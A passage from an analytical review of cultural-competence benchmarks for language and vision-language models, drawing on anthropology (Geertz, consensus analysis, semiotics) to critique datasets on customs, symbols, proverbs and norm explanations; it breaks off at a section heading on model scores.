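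Agreement is better evidence about customs than about films, because Peruvians' shared standards determine when a party guest in Peru is late, while the students' opinions have no effect on who starred in *Spartacus*. People can still be wrong about their own customs, for instance if most overestimate how often their neighbours go to church. The consensus model would then assign high confidence to the shared mistake.

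### When informants do not agree

Unlike a vote, the consensus model can be used to test its assumption that people share a culture. If the model's assumptions hold, each person's competence, expressed as a single number, should account for who agrees with whom. Romney and colleagues check this with factor analysis, a technique that looks for a few underlying quantities behind many correlations. The first factor should explain several times as much of the variation as the second, and everyone should have a positive score on the first.

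They applied the test to interviews Weller had conducted in a Guatemalan town, in which informants classified 27 diseases as contagious or not. The first factor explained 69% of the variation and the second 8%, and average competence was 0.82, so the informants evidently shared their beliefs about contagion.

Informants also sorted the same diseases by whether they needed hot or cold remedies, but these answers failed the test. The first two factors were almost equal, at 23% and 20%, and 11 of the 23 informants had negative scores. To check whether the town contained two groups with different beliefs, the researchers analysed the other 12 informants separately, but those 12 did not form a coherent group either. Romney and colleagues concluded that the informants shared no coherent set of beliefs about which diseases needed which remedies.

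If CulturalBench's annotators all had a competence of 0.8 and chose one option each, at least four of the five would agree on the right answer for about 84% of the questions. Fewer than 57% of the questions passed the vote. The comparison is rough, because annotators could tick several options or none, but it suggests that the annotators knew less than assumed or that many of the questions had no shared answer. Discarding the questions that failed hides which explanation is correct.

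The Guatemalan interviews also show how Geertz's idea of culture differs from Goodenough's. All 24 informants called measles contagious, but they split 10 to 13 on whether it needed a cold remedy. The consensus model treats that split as a failure to share knowledge. Yet two neighbours can argue over the remedy only if both understand the distinction between hot and cold. Geertz's definition requires a shared code, but not agreement on how to apply it. Hot and cold would belong to the town's culture because people used these terms in public to make sense of illness. A benchmark that keeps only the questions with agreed answers would drop the hot and cold remedies.

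### Language models as informants

In *Carefully Considering Culture*, Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) applied consensus analysis to language models. They took answers to the World Values Survey from people in ten countries, five with low ethnic diversity, including Japan and Greece, and five with high diversity, including Malaysia and Peru. They then had ten language models answer the same questions for each country, using six versions of the prompt, giving 60 sets of answers per country. The survey asks for answers on a scale, but the original consensus model handles only categories such as true and false. *Cultural consensus theory* notes that researchers can use an informal version, which makes fewer assumptions, for other kinds of data.

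For each of 12 subjects, they calculated how often the models' consensus answer matched the human one. They also calculated how much more of the variation the first factor explained for the models than for people, which indicates whether the models agree among themselves too much or too little.

| Subject | Matching answers, low-diversity countries | Matching answers, high-diversity countries | Excess agreement among models (low; high) |
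|---|---|---|---|
| Religious values | 80% | 100% | +18; +17 points |
| Corruption | 88% | 80% | +12; +23 points |
| Science and technology | 48% | 36% | +15; +20 points |
| Happiness and well-being | 36% | 44% | −31; −3 points |

On religion and corruption, the models mostly gave the right consensus answer but agreed with one another more than people did. A test that compared only average answers would have missed this excess agreement. On science and technology, the models also agreed too much, usually on the wrong answer.

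The method fits these data poorly. Five of the ten models belong to one family, Qwen, and each model answered six times, so the 60 sets of answers were far from independent. Agreement between a model's own answers is not evidence about a country, and it may explain some of the excess agreement. Romney and colleagues also designed the method for shared beliefs and warned against applying it to personal preferences, which much of the survey covers.

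Another problem is that the formula for competence ignores minus signs. In Guatemala, negative scores indicated that people did not share a culture, but in Pothugunta and Lalor's version, a respondent who consistently opposed the majority could appear highly competent.

Other researchers have relaxed the assumption of a single culture. *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI* (2024) builds on a version of the model that allows several consensus answers, so that groups within one population can each have their own. This version is better suited to surveys of divided countries, though it would not have helped with the Guatemalan data if the informants held no coherent beliefs.

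### Critics of shared and bounded culture

By the time consensus analysis appeared, many scholars already doubted that a society has one culture that its members share. The sociologist Ann Swidler, in *Culture in Action* (1986), compared culture to a tool kit of stories, habits and symbols from which people choose according to the problem they face. Two Peruvians may both know that guests come late to parties, but one mentions it to excuse himself and the other to tease a cousin who arrived on time. A question about arrival times would show that they share this knowledge, but not how each of them uses it.

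In *Writing Against Culture* (1991), the anthropologist Lila Abu-Lughod argued that the idea of "a culture" makes people seem more alike, and more different from the writer, than they are. She proposed that anthropologists write instead about particular individuals, including their arguments and changes of mind. In *Beyond "Culture"* (1992), Akhil Gupta and James Ferguson criticised the habit of picturing the world as a map on which each country has its own culture. This picture leaves out migrants and people who live along borders, as well as how colonial rule and trade shaped the places on both sides of a border.

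In *The Concept(s) of Culture* (1999), the historian William Sewell tried to save part of the concept from these attacks. He accepted that cultures are contradictory, contested and weakly bounded, but thought they have a "thin coherence". People who use the same signs can recognise the same distinctions, so they can communicate and also disagree. The Guatemalans' classification of remedies as hot or cold fits this description well.

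In "Thick Description", Geertz called it "palpable nonsense" to look for the essence of a nation in a supposedly typical small town, because one finds only small-town life there. In his view, anthropologists work in villages to study large questions, such as authority or status, in a particular case. His objection applies even more strongly to using five people from a recruitment website to represent a country.

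The beliefs about contagion are good evidence that people sometimes share a lot of knowledge, and none of these critics showed that they share none. Some knowledge also follows national borders closely, such as knowledge of military service in South Korea, the subject of one CulturalBench question, because a single law applies to the whole country. Nationality is a reasonable proxy for knowing about that, but a poor one for knowing how to greet a Yoruba elder. A benchmark builder could check how widely knowledge of each subject is shared instead of assuming that everything about a country is equally shared.

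### Six faults and an unreliable table

In *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, the published version of their review of benchmarks, AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) bring the anthropologists' criticisms into computer science. They distinguish four ways a benchmark can frame culture: as knowledge (facts and traditions), as preference (moral and political attitudes), as dynamics (what people do in a particular situation), or as bias (stereotypes in a model's output). They place CulturalBench under knowledge. They also identify six faults and list in a table which benchmarks have them.

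| Fault | What it involves | Benchmarks marked |
|---|---|---|
| Platform bias | Taking data from websites whose users are mostly Western, urban and male | 20 |
| Nation as culture | Assuming that cultural boundaries follow national borders | 6 |
| Annotators as representatives | Letting a few people answer for a whole group | 16 |
| Moral simplification | Reducing moral judgement to survey scales or yes-or-no answers | 7 |
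| Assumed consensus | Treating the majority's answer as correct | 6 |
| Missing context | Asking about a norm without its history or setting | 4 |

The table is a good checklist, but its counts are unreliable. AlKhamissi and colleagues refer throughout to 20 benchmarks, but the table has 21 rows. One of these is CoCo-LM, which their own appendix describes as a method for training language models, not a cultural test. They do not mark CulturalBench or NormAd as treating nations as cultures, although CulturalBench recruits its annotators by nationality and NormAd covers etiquette in 75 countries. They also do not mark CulturalBench as assuming consensus, although it requires four out of five people to agree. By their own definitions, at least eight benchmarks treat nations as cultures and at least seven assume consensus.

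Their text and table are also inconsistent. In the text they criticise BBQ, a test of stereotypes, for presenting its questions without any social history, but in the table they do not mark it for missing context. They also contradict themselves about Franz Boas. In the main text they cite him as an example of early anthropologists who treated culture as a list of traits, but in the appendix they credit him with opposing such lists. His 1896 essay shows that the appendix is closer to the truth. The same contradiction appeared in the 2025 preprint by AlKhamissi and colleagues and remains in the published version.

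These slips weaken the figures more than the argument. AlKhamissi and colleagues are right that builders usually treat disagreement between annotators as noise. They recommend that benchmarks instead record disputes, with the annotators' reasons and more than one accepted answer. They cite FLEAD, a technique that models each annotator's perspective separately so that the majority view does not hide the others. FLEAD can help only if builders know something about the annotators, which they often do not, and it cannot add the views of people who are not online.

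Recording a dispute also doesn't explain it. When three annotators out of five choose one answer and two choose another, the two may be guessing, or they may come from a region with a different custom. Consensus analysis can help separate these cases if there are enough questions and people, because people who share a custom will agree with one another more consistently than people who guess. Somebody still has to ask the annotators what is at stake in the dispute.

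### What people find worth mentioning

In *Culture is Not Trivia*, Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025) reviewed 57 papers from 2022 to 2024 that tested language models' cultural knowledge or tried to add to it. They found that 36% used nationality to define a culture. In about 37% of the papers, the researchers acknowledged that their proxy for culture was too narrow or too coarse, and in 40% that they covered too few cultures. In only 12% did they mention that culture changes while a benchmark stays the same.

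Zhou and colleagues think the underlying problem is the lack of a theory, and they take one from the study of language in society. Its main idea is that ways of speaking and acting point to social identities, which linguists call indexicality. In the American Midwest, for example, many people call a fizzy drink "pop", so the word can indicate that a speaker comes from there. Other Americans notice this and talk about it. Their belief that Midwesterners say "pop" becomes cultural knowledge itself, and it belongs to the people who hold it as much as to Midwesterners.

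This matters for projects such as CultureBank that collect statements about cultures from social media. According to Zhou and colleagues, such collections contain stereotypes, in the linguist William Labov's sense of features that people comment on. A post about culture shock in Japan records what a foreigner found strange, while customs that nobody comments on never enter the data. People can also keep believing a stereotype after the facts behind it have changed. The image of Pittsburghers as unpretentious and sports-loving comes from the city's industrial working class, although many residents now work in hospitals and universities.

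A stereotype in this sense can be true, since many Midwesterners do say "pop". CulturalBench avoids part of the problem because its writers come from the countries they describe. But people asked for something typical of their country will probably choose what they are used to explaining to foreigners, such as the Singaporean tissue packet. A habit so ordinary that Singaporeans never notice it would be much less likely to become a question, even if it mattered more to how they live.

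Zhou and colleagues also object to assigning each practice a fixed meaning. They cite research by Elaine Chun on Asian American high-school students who sometimes put on a "foreign" way of speaking. A student might use it with her immigrant parents to make herself easier to understand, and with a friend at school to mock someone. The boy who winks and the boy who parodies him present the same problem. Someone with only a list of facts about Asian Americans couldn't distinguish the two uses, because the difference lies in who is speaking to whom.

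For most practical purposes, they suggest replacing the goal of cultural competence with localisation, the work of adapting a product to particular users. A recipe app may need to account for which ingredients people can buy, and an image generator may need to draw the right banknotes. Developers have to state whom the product is for and what it should do, which also helps them choose the right groups. For a chatbot that gives health advice, users' understanding of medical language may matter more than their nationality.

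This advice is sensible and makes claims about a model much easier to check. But it leaves out most of what made Geertz relevant, since a company can draw the right banknotes without understanding what it means to give one in an envelope at a wedding.

### Online communities in place of countries

Another response to the problems with defining culture by nationality is to study smaller groups that people choose to join. Wen, Lim and Ma (2026), in *Handle with CARE*, cite Geertz for the aim of representing communities through thick description, and study 207 Reddit forums instead of countries. They collected 9,947 comments from 2020 on 2,166 news articles about COVID-19. For each post, they took the direct replies with the most votes, up to five, as a sample of how the forum reacted.

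Two of Google's models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, wrote comments on each article. In one condition, the model saw only the news. In another, it was also given the forum's name. In a third, it read the forum's description of itself and reasoned step by step about the community's values before writing. GPT-5 then labelled the tone of the real and simulated comments with words such as "sarcastic" or "resentful". People who checked a sample of these labels accepted 96.6% of them.

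Information about the forum made the models better at reproducing its general character, such as how negative it usually was, but hardly helped them predict its reaction to a particular article. Gemini 3.1 matched the community's attitude (positive, negative or mixed) 59% of the time with no information about the forum, 63% with its name and 62% with the full description. Gemini 2.5 did slightly worse with more information.

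The difference is clearest with sarcasm. About 22% of the real comments were sarcastic, compared with 37% of those Gemini 2.5 wrote without knowing the forum. With the description and step-by-step reasoning, its share fell to 22%, almost the same as in the real comments. But the model still didn't use sarcasm at the right times, and the share of its comments that matched the tone of a real reply to the same article fell from 36% to 31%. Adding the description and reasoning made Gemini 2.5 more accurate about tone for 71 forums and less accurate for 103.

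The most popular real comment on a forum matched the community's attitude only 68% of the time, so the models' rate of about 60% was not far below it. People who had chosen to join the same forum and were reading the same article often reacted differently. Using smaller groups reduces the problem of assuming that everyone agrees, but does not remove it.

CARE comes closer to Geertz's concept of culture than a quiz about countries does, because its tone labels distinguish sincere remarks from mocking ones and tie each remark to a particular event. A label such as "sarcastic" still leaves out what the remark mocks and why other members find it funny. The researchers also left out replies to comments, since these tend to drift away from the news. In those replies, members tell each other that a joke was in bad taste, or that real members of the forum don't talk like that. Zhou and colleagues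 had recommended studying such exchanges, because people who argue about what belongs in their community also show what they think that community is.

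## Testing whether models grasp what symbols mean

A person can name everything in a picture and still miss what it conveys. *CultureVLM* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that recognises an eagle as a bird but does not connect it with the United States. Another model might identify a lotus without knowing that it stands for purity and spiritual enlightenment in India. The paper's dataset, however, starts from 19,682 named things, including dishes, festivals and landmarks, that GPT-4o extracted from Wikipedia. GPT-4o also wrote the questions, which ask a model to name the thing in a photograph, recall facts about it or apply those facts to a situation. A question about the lotus may concern its meaning or just where the plant grows. Other researchers have tried to test meaning more directly, using pictures of fire, paintings, emoji, proverbs and gestures.

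### Denotation and connotation

Yadav, Tilton and colleagues (2025) argue in *Cultural Evaluations of Vision-Language Models Have a Lot to Learn from Cultural Theory* that people who build benchmarks for these models, which take images as well as text, should borrow from semiotics, the study of signs. The Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure divided a sign into its form, such as a word or an image, and the concept it represents. Only convention connects the two, so the same form can represent different concepts in different places. A circle of thumb and forefinger means "OK" in the United States but is a serious insult in Turkey and Brazil.

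The French critic Roland Barthes applied this kind of analysis to images. He distinguished denotation, which is what an image literally shows, from connotation, which is what it conveys by convention. An advertisement for pasta may show tomatoes, a net shopping bag and the colours of the Italian flag. Viewers who know the associations take these together to mean Italianness, though it is not stated in the picture.

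The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce sorted signs by how they relate to what they represent. A portrait resembles its sitter, smoke has a causal connection with fire, and a word depends on convention. Peirce used "symbol" only for signs that depend on convention, whereas Geertz used it for anything that carries a conception. Yadav and colleagues draw three questions for test builders from another part of Peirce's theory: whether the model can recognise the form, whether it can connect the form with a real situation, and whether it knows the idea that people share about the form. They think most models manage the first, are inconsistent on the second and rarely manage the third, but they ran no experiment.

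They do illustrate how rarely builders ask the third question. One benchmark includes a photograph of a Filipino rice cake, with questions about what the cake is called and when people usually sell it, but none about whether it has any religious significance or who typically makes and eats it.

Yadav and colleagues propose a contrastive task. A model is given a picture of a white dove at a peace rally and two captions, "A white bird in flight" and "A dove symbolising peace at the peace rally", and must pick the one that conveys the cultural meaning. The task has a serious flaw, because only the second caption mentions a meaning, so a model could choose it without using the picture. Test designers could fix this by keeping the captions and changing the picture. The caption about peace would fit a photograph of the rally, but not one of a dove coming out of a magician's hat.

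### Fire at festivals and in emergencies

Fire can be part of a celebration, an act of worship or a disaster, so a picture of flames can mean very different things. In *Seeing Symbols, Missing Cultures*, Yu, Chu and colleagues (2025) showed nine vision-language models 77 pictures of fire. Thirty came from Western festivals, 37 from non-Western traditions, and ten from emergencies such as wildfires and burning buildings. They used the same prompt for every picture, asking the model to identify "the cultural event or tradition" and give a specific name and a general category.

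Two people then read the answers and noted whether each one contained details specific to the culture or relied on what the researchers call a symbolic shortcut, such as assuming that fire and a crowd must mean a festival. Agreement between the two readers, measured by kappa, was 0.87. This table shows, for three of the models, the share of pictures each identified correctly.

| Event | GPT-4o | Claude 4 Opus | Qwen2.5-VL 72B |
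|---|---|---|---|
| Burning Man (United States) | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Las Fallas (Spain) | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Lewes Bonfire (England) | 70% | 40% | 20% |
| Guy Fawkes Night (Britain) | 33% | 67% | 0% |
| Inti Raymi (Peru) | 43% | 29% | 14% |
| Samhuinn (Scotland) | 7% | 0% | 10% |
| Sadeh (Iran) | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Huobajie (Yi people, China) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Emergencies | 100% | 100% | 70% |

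A festival's fame explains the pattern better than Western bias in the training data, which is the explanation Yu and colleagues give. The models did nearly as badly on Samhuinn, a Scottish festival, as on Sadeh, and most of them did better on Inti Raymi than on Samhuinn. The samples are also small. All the scores for Guy Fawkes Night are multiples of a third, so there may have been only three pictures of it. The categories also overlap. The Lewes Bonfire is a Guy Fawkes celebration, and a model that labelled it Guy Fawkes Night would presumably be marked wrong.

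The most worrying errors came when models mistook emergencies for celebrations. Claude 3.7 Sonnet identified one emergency as Las Fallas, and both versions of Cohere's Aya Vision identified one as Guy Fawkes Night. Across the nine models, 10 of the 90 answers about emergencies were wrong. That is a low rate given that the question presented each image as a cultural event, a wording the researchers chose as a stress test. They acknowledge that a neutral question, such as what the image shows, might produce fewer of these errors.

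The study is weaker evidence about meaning than its title suggests, because the prompt asked only for a name and a category. In the researchers' example of a good answer, GPT-4o recognises Huobajie, the Torch Festival, from the bonfires, the night-time setting and clothes that resemble Yi dress. (The example is hard to reconcile with the results, in which every model scored zero on Huobajie.) The visual details are good evidence that the picture shows the Torch Festival, but they do not explain why the Yi carry torches or what the fire means to them.

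### Five levels of looking at a painting

A larger project with the same lead author does require interpretation. For *VULCA-BENCH*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 7,410 pairs, each an artwork and a critique that specialists wrote in Chinese and English. The works come from eight groups that the researchers call traditions, though one is the collection of the Hermitage Museum in St Petersburg. Western and Chinese works make up 82% of the total.

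Yu and colleagues adapted their framework from the art historian Erwin Panofsky, who distinguished recognising the objects in a picture, identifying its conventional themes and symbols, and interpreting the outlook it expresses. They divide these three steps into five levels, which they illustrate with a Chinese ink painting of plum blossom.

| Level | What the viewer understands about the painting |
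|---|---|
| 1. Visual perception | It shows plum blossom |
| 2. Technical analysis | The artist used ink wash |
| 3. Cultural symbolism | Plum blossom stands for resilience in hardship |
| 4. Historical context | The work belongs to the "Four Gentlemen" tradition |
| 5. Philosophical aesthetics | It aims at *qiyun shengdong*, or "spirit resonance" |

The researchers listed 25 to 30 points that a critique might cover for each tradition, 225 in all, spread over five levels. In a pilot test, five models wrote critiques of 336 works, 48 from each of seven traditions. A program then searched each critique for keywords and synonyms associated with each point. The score is the share of the tradition's points that the program matched, so a critique that matches 21 of the 30 Chinese points scores 70%.

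| Model | Levels 1–2 | Levels 3–5 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 58% | 31 |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 47% | 40 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 86% | 54% | 31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 48% | 36 |
| GLM-4V-Flash | 78% | 41% | 38 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that interpretation is a qualitatively different ability from perception. Their scores don't isolate symbolism, because the researchers combine it with history and aesthetics. Even a perfect critic's scores would fall somewhat, since not every painting contains a symbolic motif. The specialists' own critiques covered at least 93% of the points on the first two levels and 70% to 89% on the other three, but the models' scores fell more steeply.

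A greater problem is that the program gives credit for mentioning a point, even if the critique gets it wrong. When GPT-4o wrote about a Song dynasty landscape, it used the term *qiyun shengdong* twice but never connected it with anything in the picture, whereas a specialist pointed to the layers of mist, the varied rhythm of the brushstrokes and the empty areas. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a Dutch market scene from the 1560s as a meditation on death, but that reading depends on a convention of the following century, and the painting celebrates prosperity. Both critiques contain the kind of vocabulary the program looks for, and the second is the kind of misreading a test of symbolism should catch.

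Another experiment in the same paper casts doubt on the size of the gap. GPT-4o, given no examples in the prompt, scored 99.8% on Chinese and Western works by the same measure, although it had scored 65.3% overall in the pilot. Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to their keyword lists, which are fuller for Chinese and Western art. But those works make up the great majority of the full collection, so if GPT-4o came close to 100% on them, it should have scored at least 82% on the full collection, not the 63.5% it did. The critiques are a valuable resource, and the researchers present the score only as a rough diagnostic, but the score is not yet good evidence of how far models fall short on symbolism.

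### Emoji as puzzles

Tests with exact answers avoid the problem of keywords. *Cognitive Mismatch in Multimodal Large Language Models for Discrete Symbol Understanding* (Li, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on handwriting, mathematics, physics, chemistry and emoji. The emoji tasks have three levels. At the first, a model turns emoji into an English word, for example a pine and an apple into "pineapple". At the second, it identifies an English idiom from a row of emoji. At the third, it identifies a Chinese idiom, which the emoji often represent through a pun or a cultural association.

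GPT-4o had an F1 of 55.8 out of 100 on the English words and 35.2 on the English idioms. It got 3.3% of the four-character Chinese idioms exactly right and 5.0% of the longer ones. The best open model, Qwen2.5-VL, did worse. Models recovered single Chinese characters much more often than whole idioms, so they usually understood some of the pictures without identifying the whole phrase.

One error involved a row of three emoji showing a smiling face, a light bulb and a prohibition sign. The answer was "not the brightest bulb", but the model ignored the prohibition sign and answered "bright idea". In a Chinese puzzle, a picture of a bucket (*tǒng*) stood for a similar-sounding word meaning "same" (*tóng*), but the model looked for a link between the colours of the first two emoji.

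The drop at the third level has at least two possible causes, because the language changes along with the difficulty. Chinese idioms written in emoji may be harder than English ones, or these models may have seen fewer of them. The tasks also have little to do with connotation. The bucket means "same" only within the puzzle, since Chinese speakers do not associate buckets with sameness. Solving the puzzle takes ingenuity and knowledge of how the language sounds. Both are worth testing, but someone could be very good at such puzzles without knowing what a bucket conveys at a wedding or a funeral.

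### Proverbs, word for word and in use

Proverbs seem well suited to testing connotation because their conventional meanings differ from their literal ones. In *Easy to Complete, Hard to Choose*, Mensa, Zane and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 100 common Italian proverbs. The models correctly completed 67% to 96% of the proverbs when given the first half. The researchers then offered four wrong endings and the option "none of the others", which was always correct. Accuracy ranged from 86% for OpenAI's o3 to 4% for Google's Gemma 3. When the researchers added the true ending to the list, o3 scored 98% and Gemma 3 scored 48%.

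Mensa and colleagues infer that models rely on memorised patterns and lack a deeper understanding of meaning, but some of the errors suggest otherwise. The proverb *A buon intenditor, poche parole* means that a person who understands needs few words. One wrong ending, "zero chatter", changes the wording but keeps most of the sense. Endings of this kind were the most common type of error for nearly all the models and made up 87% of o3's errors. The test measures attention to wording more than understanding of proverbs, because a model that picks "zero chatter" has failed to follow the instruction to complete the proverb exactly but has probably understood what the missing words mean.

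*MasalBench*, by Kalhor and Bahrak (2026), comes closer to testing how people use symbols. It has 1,000 short dialogues in which the second speaker replies with a Persian proverb, and the model has to choose what that speaker meant. In the sample dialogue, a man called Sirvan answers, "Soup uneaten and mouth burnt", which Iranians say when someone gets the blame or the harm without having had the benefit. The wrong options are a literal reading, a plausible mistake and something irrelevant. All eight models scored between 90% and 94%, and they chose the literal reading at most 2% of the time. Even these fairly small or older models did well, so conventional Persian proverbs are no longer much of an obstacle.

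The models did worse when they had to choose which of two English proverbs was equivalent to a Persian one. The best, DeepSeek R1, was right 79% of the time and the weakest 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. The wrong option often shared words or imagery with the Persian proverb, so a model had to compare what the proverbs are used for.

A model could often find the right option in the dialogues from the situation alone, which limits what the high scores show. Kalhor and Bahrak wrote 100 of the dialogues themselves and checked the rest, which Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote from each proverb's dictionary meaning. The second speaker therefore uses the proverb in its standard sense, and the first speaker's remark sets it up. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, Uzor, Lemofouet and Anyanwu (2026) similarly found that multiple choice allows pattern-matching to pass for understanding, and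 they recommend human evaluation as the standard.

### Gestures, gifts and rituals

*NORMVIZ* (Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2026) cites Geertz's 1973 book and tests whether models can judge visible behaviour by local conventions. It solves the problem with the dove captions by varying the picture. It has 3,272 pairs of images from 16 countries, and the images in each pair differ only in a detail that matters in that country. In one pair, a guest at a celebration in Japan gives a plate decorated with four koi in one image and three in the other. Only the plate with four is offensive, because the Japanese word for four sounds like the word for death. The bucket in the Chinese puzzle also depends on a pun, but the Japanese pun affects what people give each other.

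The researchers took the conventions from CulturalBench and two other text collections, and made most of the pictures with image generators. Only 7% of the pairs are images found on the web. Three people from the relevant country judged each pair, which stayed in the benchmark if a majority agreed about each image and the pictures matched their descriptions. The model sees one image at a time, with the name of the country, and has to classify the behaviour as culturally significant, offensive or neutral. It gets credit only if it classifies both images in a pair correctly, which random guessing would do 11% of the time.

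Gemini 3 Flash judged both images correctly in 25.3% of the pairs, and GPT-5.2 did so in 22.7%. These are the most recent models in any of the studies of symbols discussed here, though neither is its maker's newest. To test whether the models had failed to see the detail or to judge it, the researchers replaced the pictures with written descriptions. GPT-5.2's score then rose to 45.3% and Gemini 3 Flash's to 40.8%. Poor vision therefore accounts for a large part of the problem, but even with written descriptions, GPT-5.2 misjudged at least one image in more than half of the pairs.

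Some of the remaining errors may come from the labels. Picking up food with chopsticks is labelled neutral, but it is arguably culturally significant. Training results suggest that the boundary between the two labels matters. After Yerukola and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-VL 4B, on 64,000 other images with explanations, its score rose from 14.9% to 27.7%, overtaking Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers had removed the benchmark's own conventions from the training data, so the model had not just memorised the answers. Its F1 rose by 21 points for neutral behaviour and 18 for offensive behaviour, but hardly changed for significant behaviour. The model may have learned something about manners, and also where the benchmark's builders draw the line between significant and neutral.

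*SafeGesture*, a 2026 benchmark of hand gestures, separates recognition from interpretation even more clearly. Its strongest model named the gestures correctly 98.4% of the time. But when a model was told which gesture it was looking at and asked what the gesture implied for safety in a given scenario, it was right only 50.0% of the time. Its macro-F1 was lower than that of a rule that always gives the most common answer for the scenario. The 4,800 items cover only 48 combinations of gesture and scenario, each with a single correct label, so the result depends on fewer distinct decisions than the number of items suggests. Still, it is the most direct evidence that a model can name a sign almost perfectly and often fail to work out what it means in a situation.

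### The cipher clerk and the literary critic

Geertz thought Ryle's phrase "established codes" made the analyst sound like a "cipher clerk", when the work is much more like a literary critic's. A critic works out what a passage does in a particular text, for particular readers, instead of looking up each sign in a codebook. Most of these tests rely on such a codebook. Their builders decide that the dove means peace, plum blossom means resilience and four fish mean death, and then check whether the model gives the same meanings.

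A benchmark builder can reply that conventional meanings are a necessary first layer. The five levels of *VULCA-BENCH* reflect this idea, and *Tanawpamana* (2026), a test about heritage sites in the Philippines, likewise distinguishes identifying a site from knowing facts about it. Geertz's examples support the reply, since nobody can parody a wink without knowing what a wink is. If a cartoonist draws a dove in a bulletproof vest, only readers who connect doves with peace will get the joke. A model that does not know that the Japanese word for four sounds like the word for death cannot understand why a host looks dismayed at a plate of fish. Failing a codebook test is therefore informative if the model could see the picture and the scoring is sound.

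Passing such a test is less informative, partly because higher layers remain untested. Another reason is that a viewer often has to understand the situation to know which convention applies, although the image of layers suggests that decoding comes before interpretation. The model that interpreted the Dutch market scene as a meditation on death had learned a real convention but applied it to a painting that predates it. A codebook for Brazil would define a circle made with thumb and forefinger as an insult, but a Brazilian who sees a foreign tourist make one may conclude that the tourist means "OK" and doesn't know the local meaning.

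Builders can add situations to the codebook, as *SafeGesture* does with its scenarios. This helps, but somebody has to settle each combination in advance, and people keep using signs in ways nobody has listed. They also use them insincerely. Suppose Sirvan did eat the soup, everyone at the table knows it, and he complains of a burnt mouth anyway. His friends would take the proverb as a joke or as cheek. Kalhor and Bahrak could test for this by writing a second version of each dialogue, in which the facts no longer fit the proverb, and asking what the speaker means. A model that relied on the dictionary meaning would give the same answer both times.

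## Scoring a model's explanations instead of its answers

A gap in a model's understanding, such as knowing only the dictionary meaning of a proverb, should be easier to find if the model also has to explain its answer. In *CURE*, Vo and Koyejo (2026) built a set of tests on this idea, citing Geertz's distinction between thin and thick description. They call their method "thick evaluation", a phrase taken from Rida Qadri and colleagues, who used it for a different procedure that relies on people from the culture in question.

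Vo and Koyejo distinguish three kinds of test. A thin test asks about a norm or value without context, as an opinion survey does. A "thin-with-context" test describes a person and a situation but still accepts only a label, such as yes or no. A thick test also requires an explanation of two to four sentences, which an LLM judge then scores. They never ran a test without context. The results they call thin come from yes-or-no questions about a situation, so those results are not direct evidence about surveys.

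### Where the questions came from

Vo and Koyejo used four datasets, of which they wrote only one, SpecNorm. *NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) started from the etiquette pages of the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational website that draws on interviews with members of each community. A language model turned norms from 75 countries into 2,633 very short stories that do not name the country. Each story comes with a rule of thumb and a label, which is "yes" if the character follows the norm, "no" if the character breaks it, and "neutral" if neither applies. Online workers from the United States, Mexico and India checked 300 of the stories and on average endorsed 84% of what they checked.

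The CASA dataset has a different purpose. *Evaluating Cultural and Social Awareness of LLM Web Agents* (Qiu, Fabbri and colleagues, 2024) uses it to test whether models that shop or browse for a user notice when a request would cause offence. In one query, the user wants a loudly ticking clock for a friend in China who has just had a baby. Clocks are unlucky gifts there because of a phrase that means "sending off to the end". The matching harmless query asks for a baby blanket. GPT-4o generated the queries, and three native speakers from each of the 17 countries checked the norms.

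For *CultureBank*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) collected 720,000 English comments on TikTok posts with hashtags such as #cultureshock, and later added material from Reddit. Language models extracted claims about what people in a group do, clustered similar claims and summarised each cluster, producing about 23,000 statements. Another model then invented a person and a question for each statement. For the statement that Japanese people do not tip, the question was what gesture means "thank you" in Japan.

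SpecNorm is about groups within countries. Vo and Koyejo began with about 150,000 statements from a dataset that Fung, Zhao and colleagues built mainly from Wikipedia for *No Culture Left Behind* (2024). One statement is that married people in southern China give red envelopes at New Year to unmarried people, most of whom are children. Vo and Koyejo found 10,625 statements that mentioned a region, an ethnic group or a religion, and selected 3,766 of them, covering 145 countries. A language model used each selected statement to write a persona, a situation and a question about whether some behaviour was acceptable. An item based on the red envelope statement could be about an unmarried 30-year-old man in Guangzhou whose married cousin offers him an envelope.

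This improves on treating each nation as one culture, since two thirds of the items mention an ethnic group. The evidence that the statements are true is weaker. Fung and colleagues' dataset covers more than 2,500 ethnic and linguistic groups, but they had five people, from backgrounds such as Chinese, Korean and Indian, check ten random samples from each stage of processing. About 93% of the finished true statements passed. Vo and Koyejo also had people review the scenarios, but do not report whether any reviewer belonged to the groups described.

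### One dinner in two formats

In a NormAd story about Egypt, Michael has dinner at his friend Tom's house and finishes everything on his plate to show how much he enjoyed the meal. The rule of thumb is that a guest should leave a little food, to signify abundance and show appreciation. Michael broke the rule, so the gold answer is "no".

In thin mode, the model reads the story and gives a label, and a program checks whether the label matches the gold answer, so a lucky guess gets full credit. In thick mode, the prompt names the country and tells the model to choose a label and then explain it, identifying the norm that applies. The judge, GPT-5, receives the rule of thumb and the explanation, with instructions to approve the explanation only if it restates or paraphrases the rule without losing any essential element.

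Suppose one model writes that Egyptian guests leave a little food to show appreciation and signify abundance. This explanation passes, although it only states the rule. Another model writes that a clean plate could suggest to Tom that he had served too little, so Michael's compliment might sound like a complaint. This is closer to a thick description because it explains how Tom could misunderstand Michael, but it would probably fail because it omits the custom of leaving some food. The judge does not receive the story, so it cannot give credit for explaining what went wrong at Tom's table.

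Vo and Koyejo call this score coverage, and use a different score for each of the other datasets. For specificity, an explanation has to state the subgroup's norm. "Chinese people give red envelopes at New Year" would fail because it leaves out the southern custom about who gives them to whom. For connotation, the explanation has to say what a symbol conveys and apply this to the user's request, so a model has to tell the user why the clock would upset the new parent. For coherence, the explanation has to connect the persona, the situation and the norm.

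### What the ten models scored

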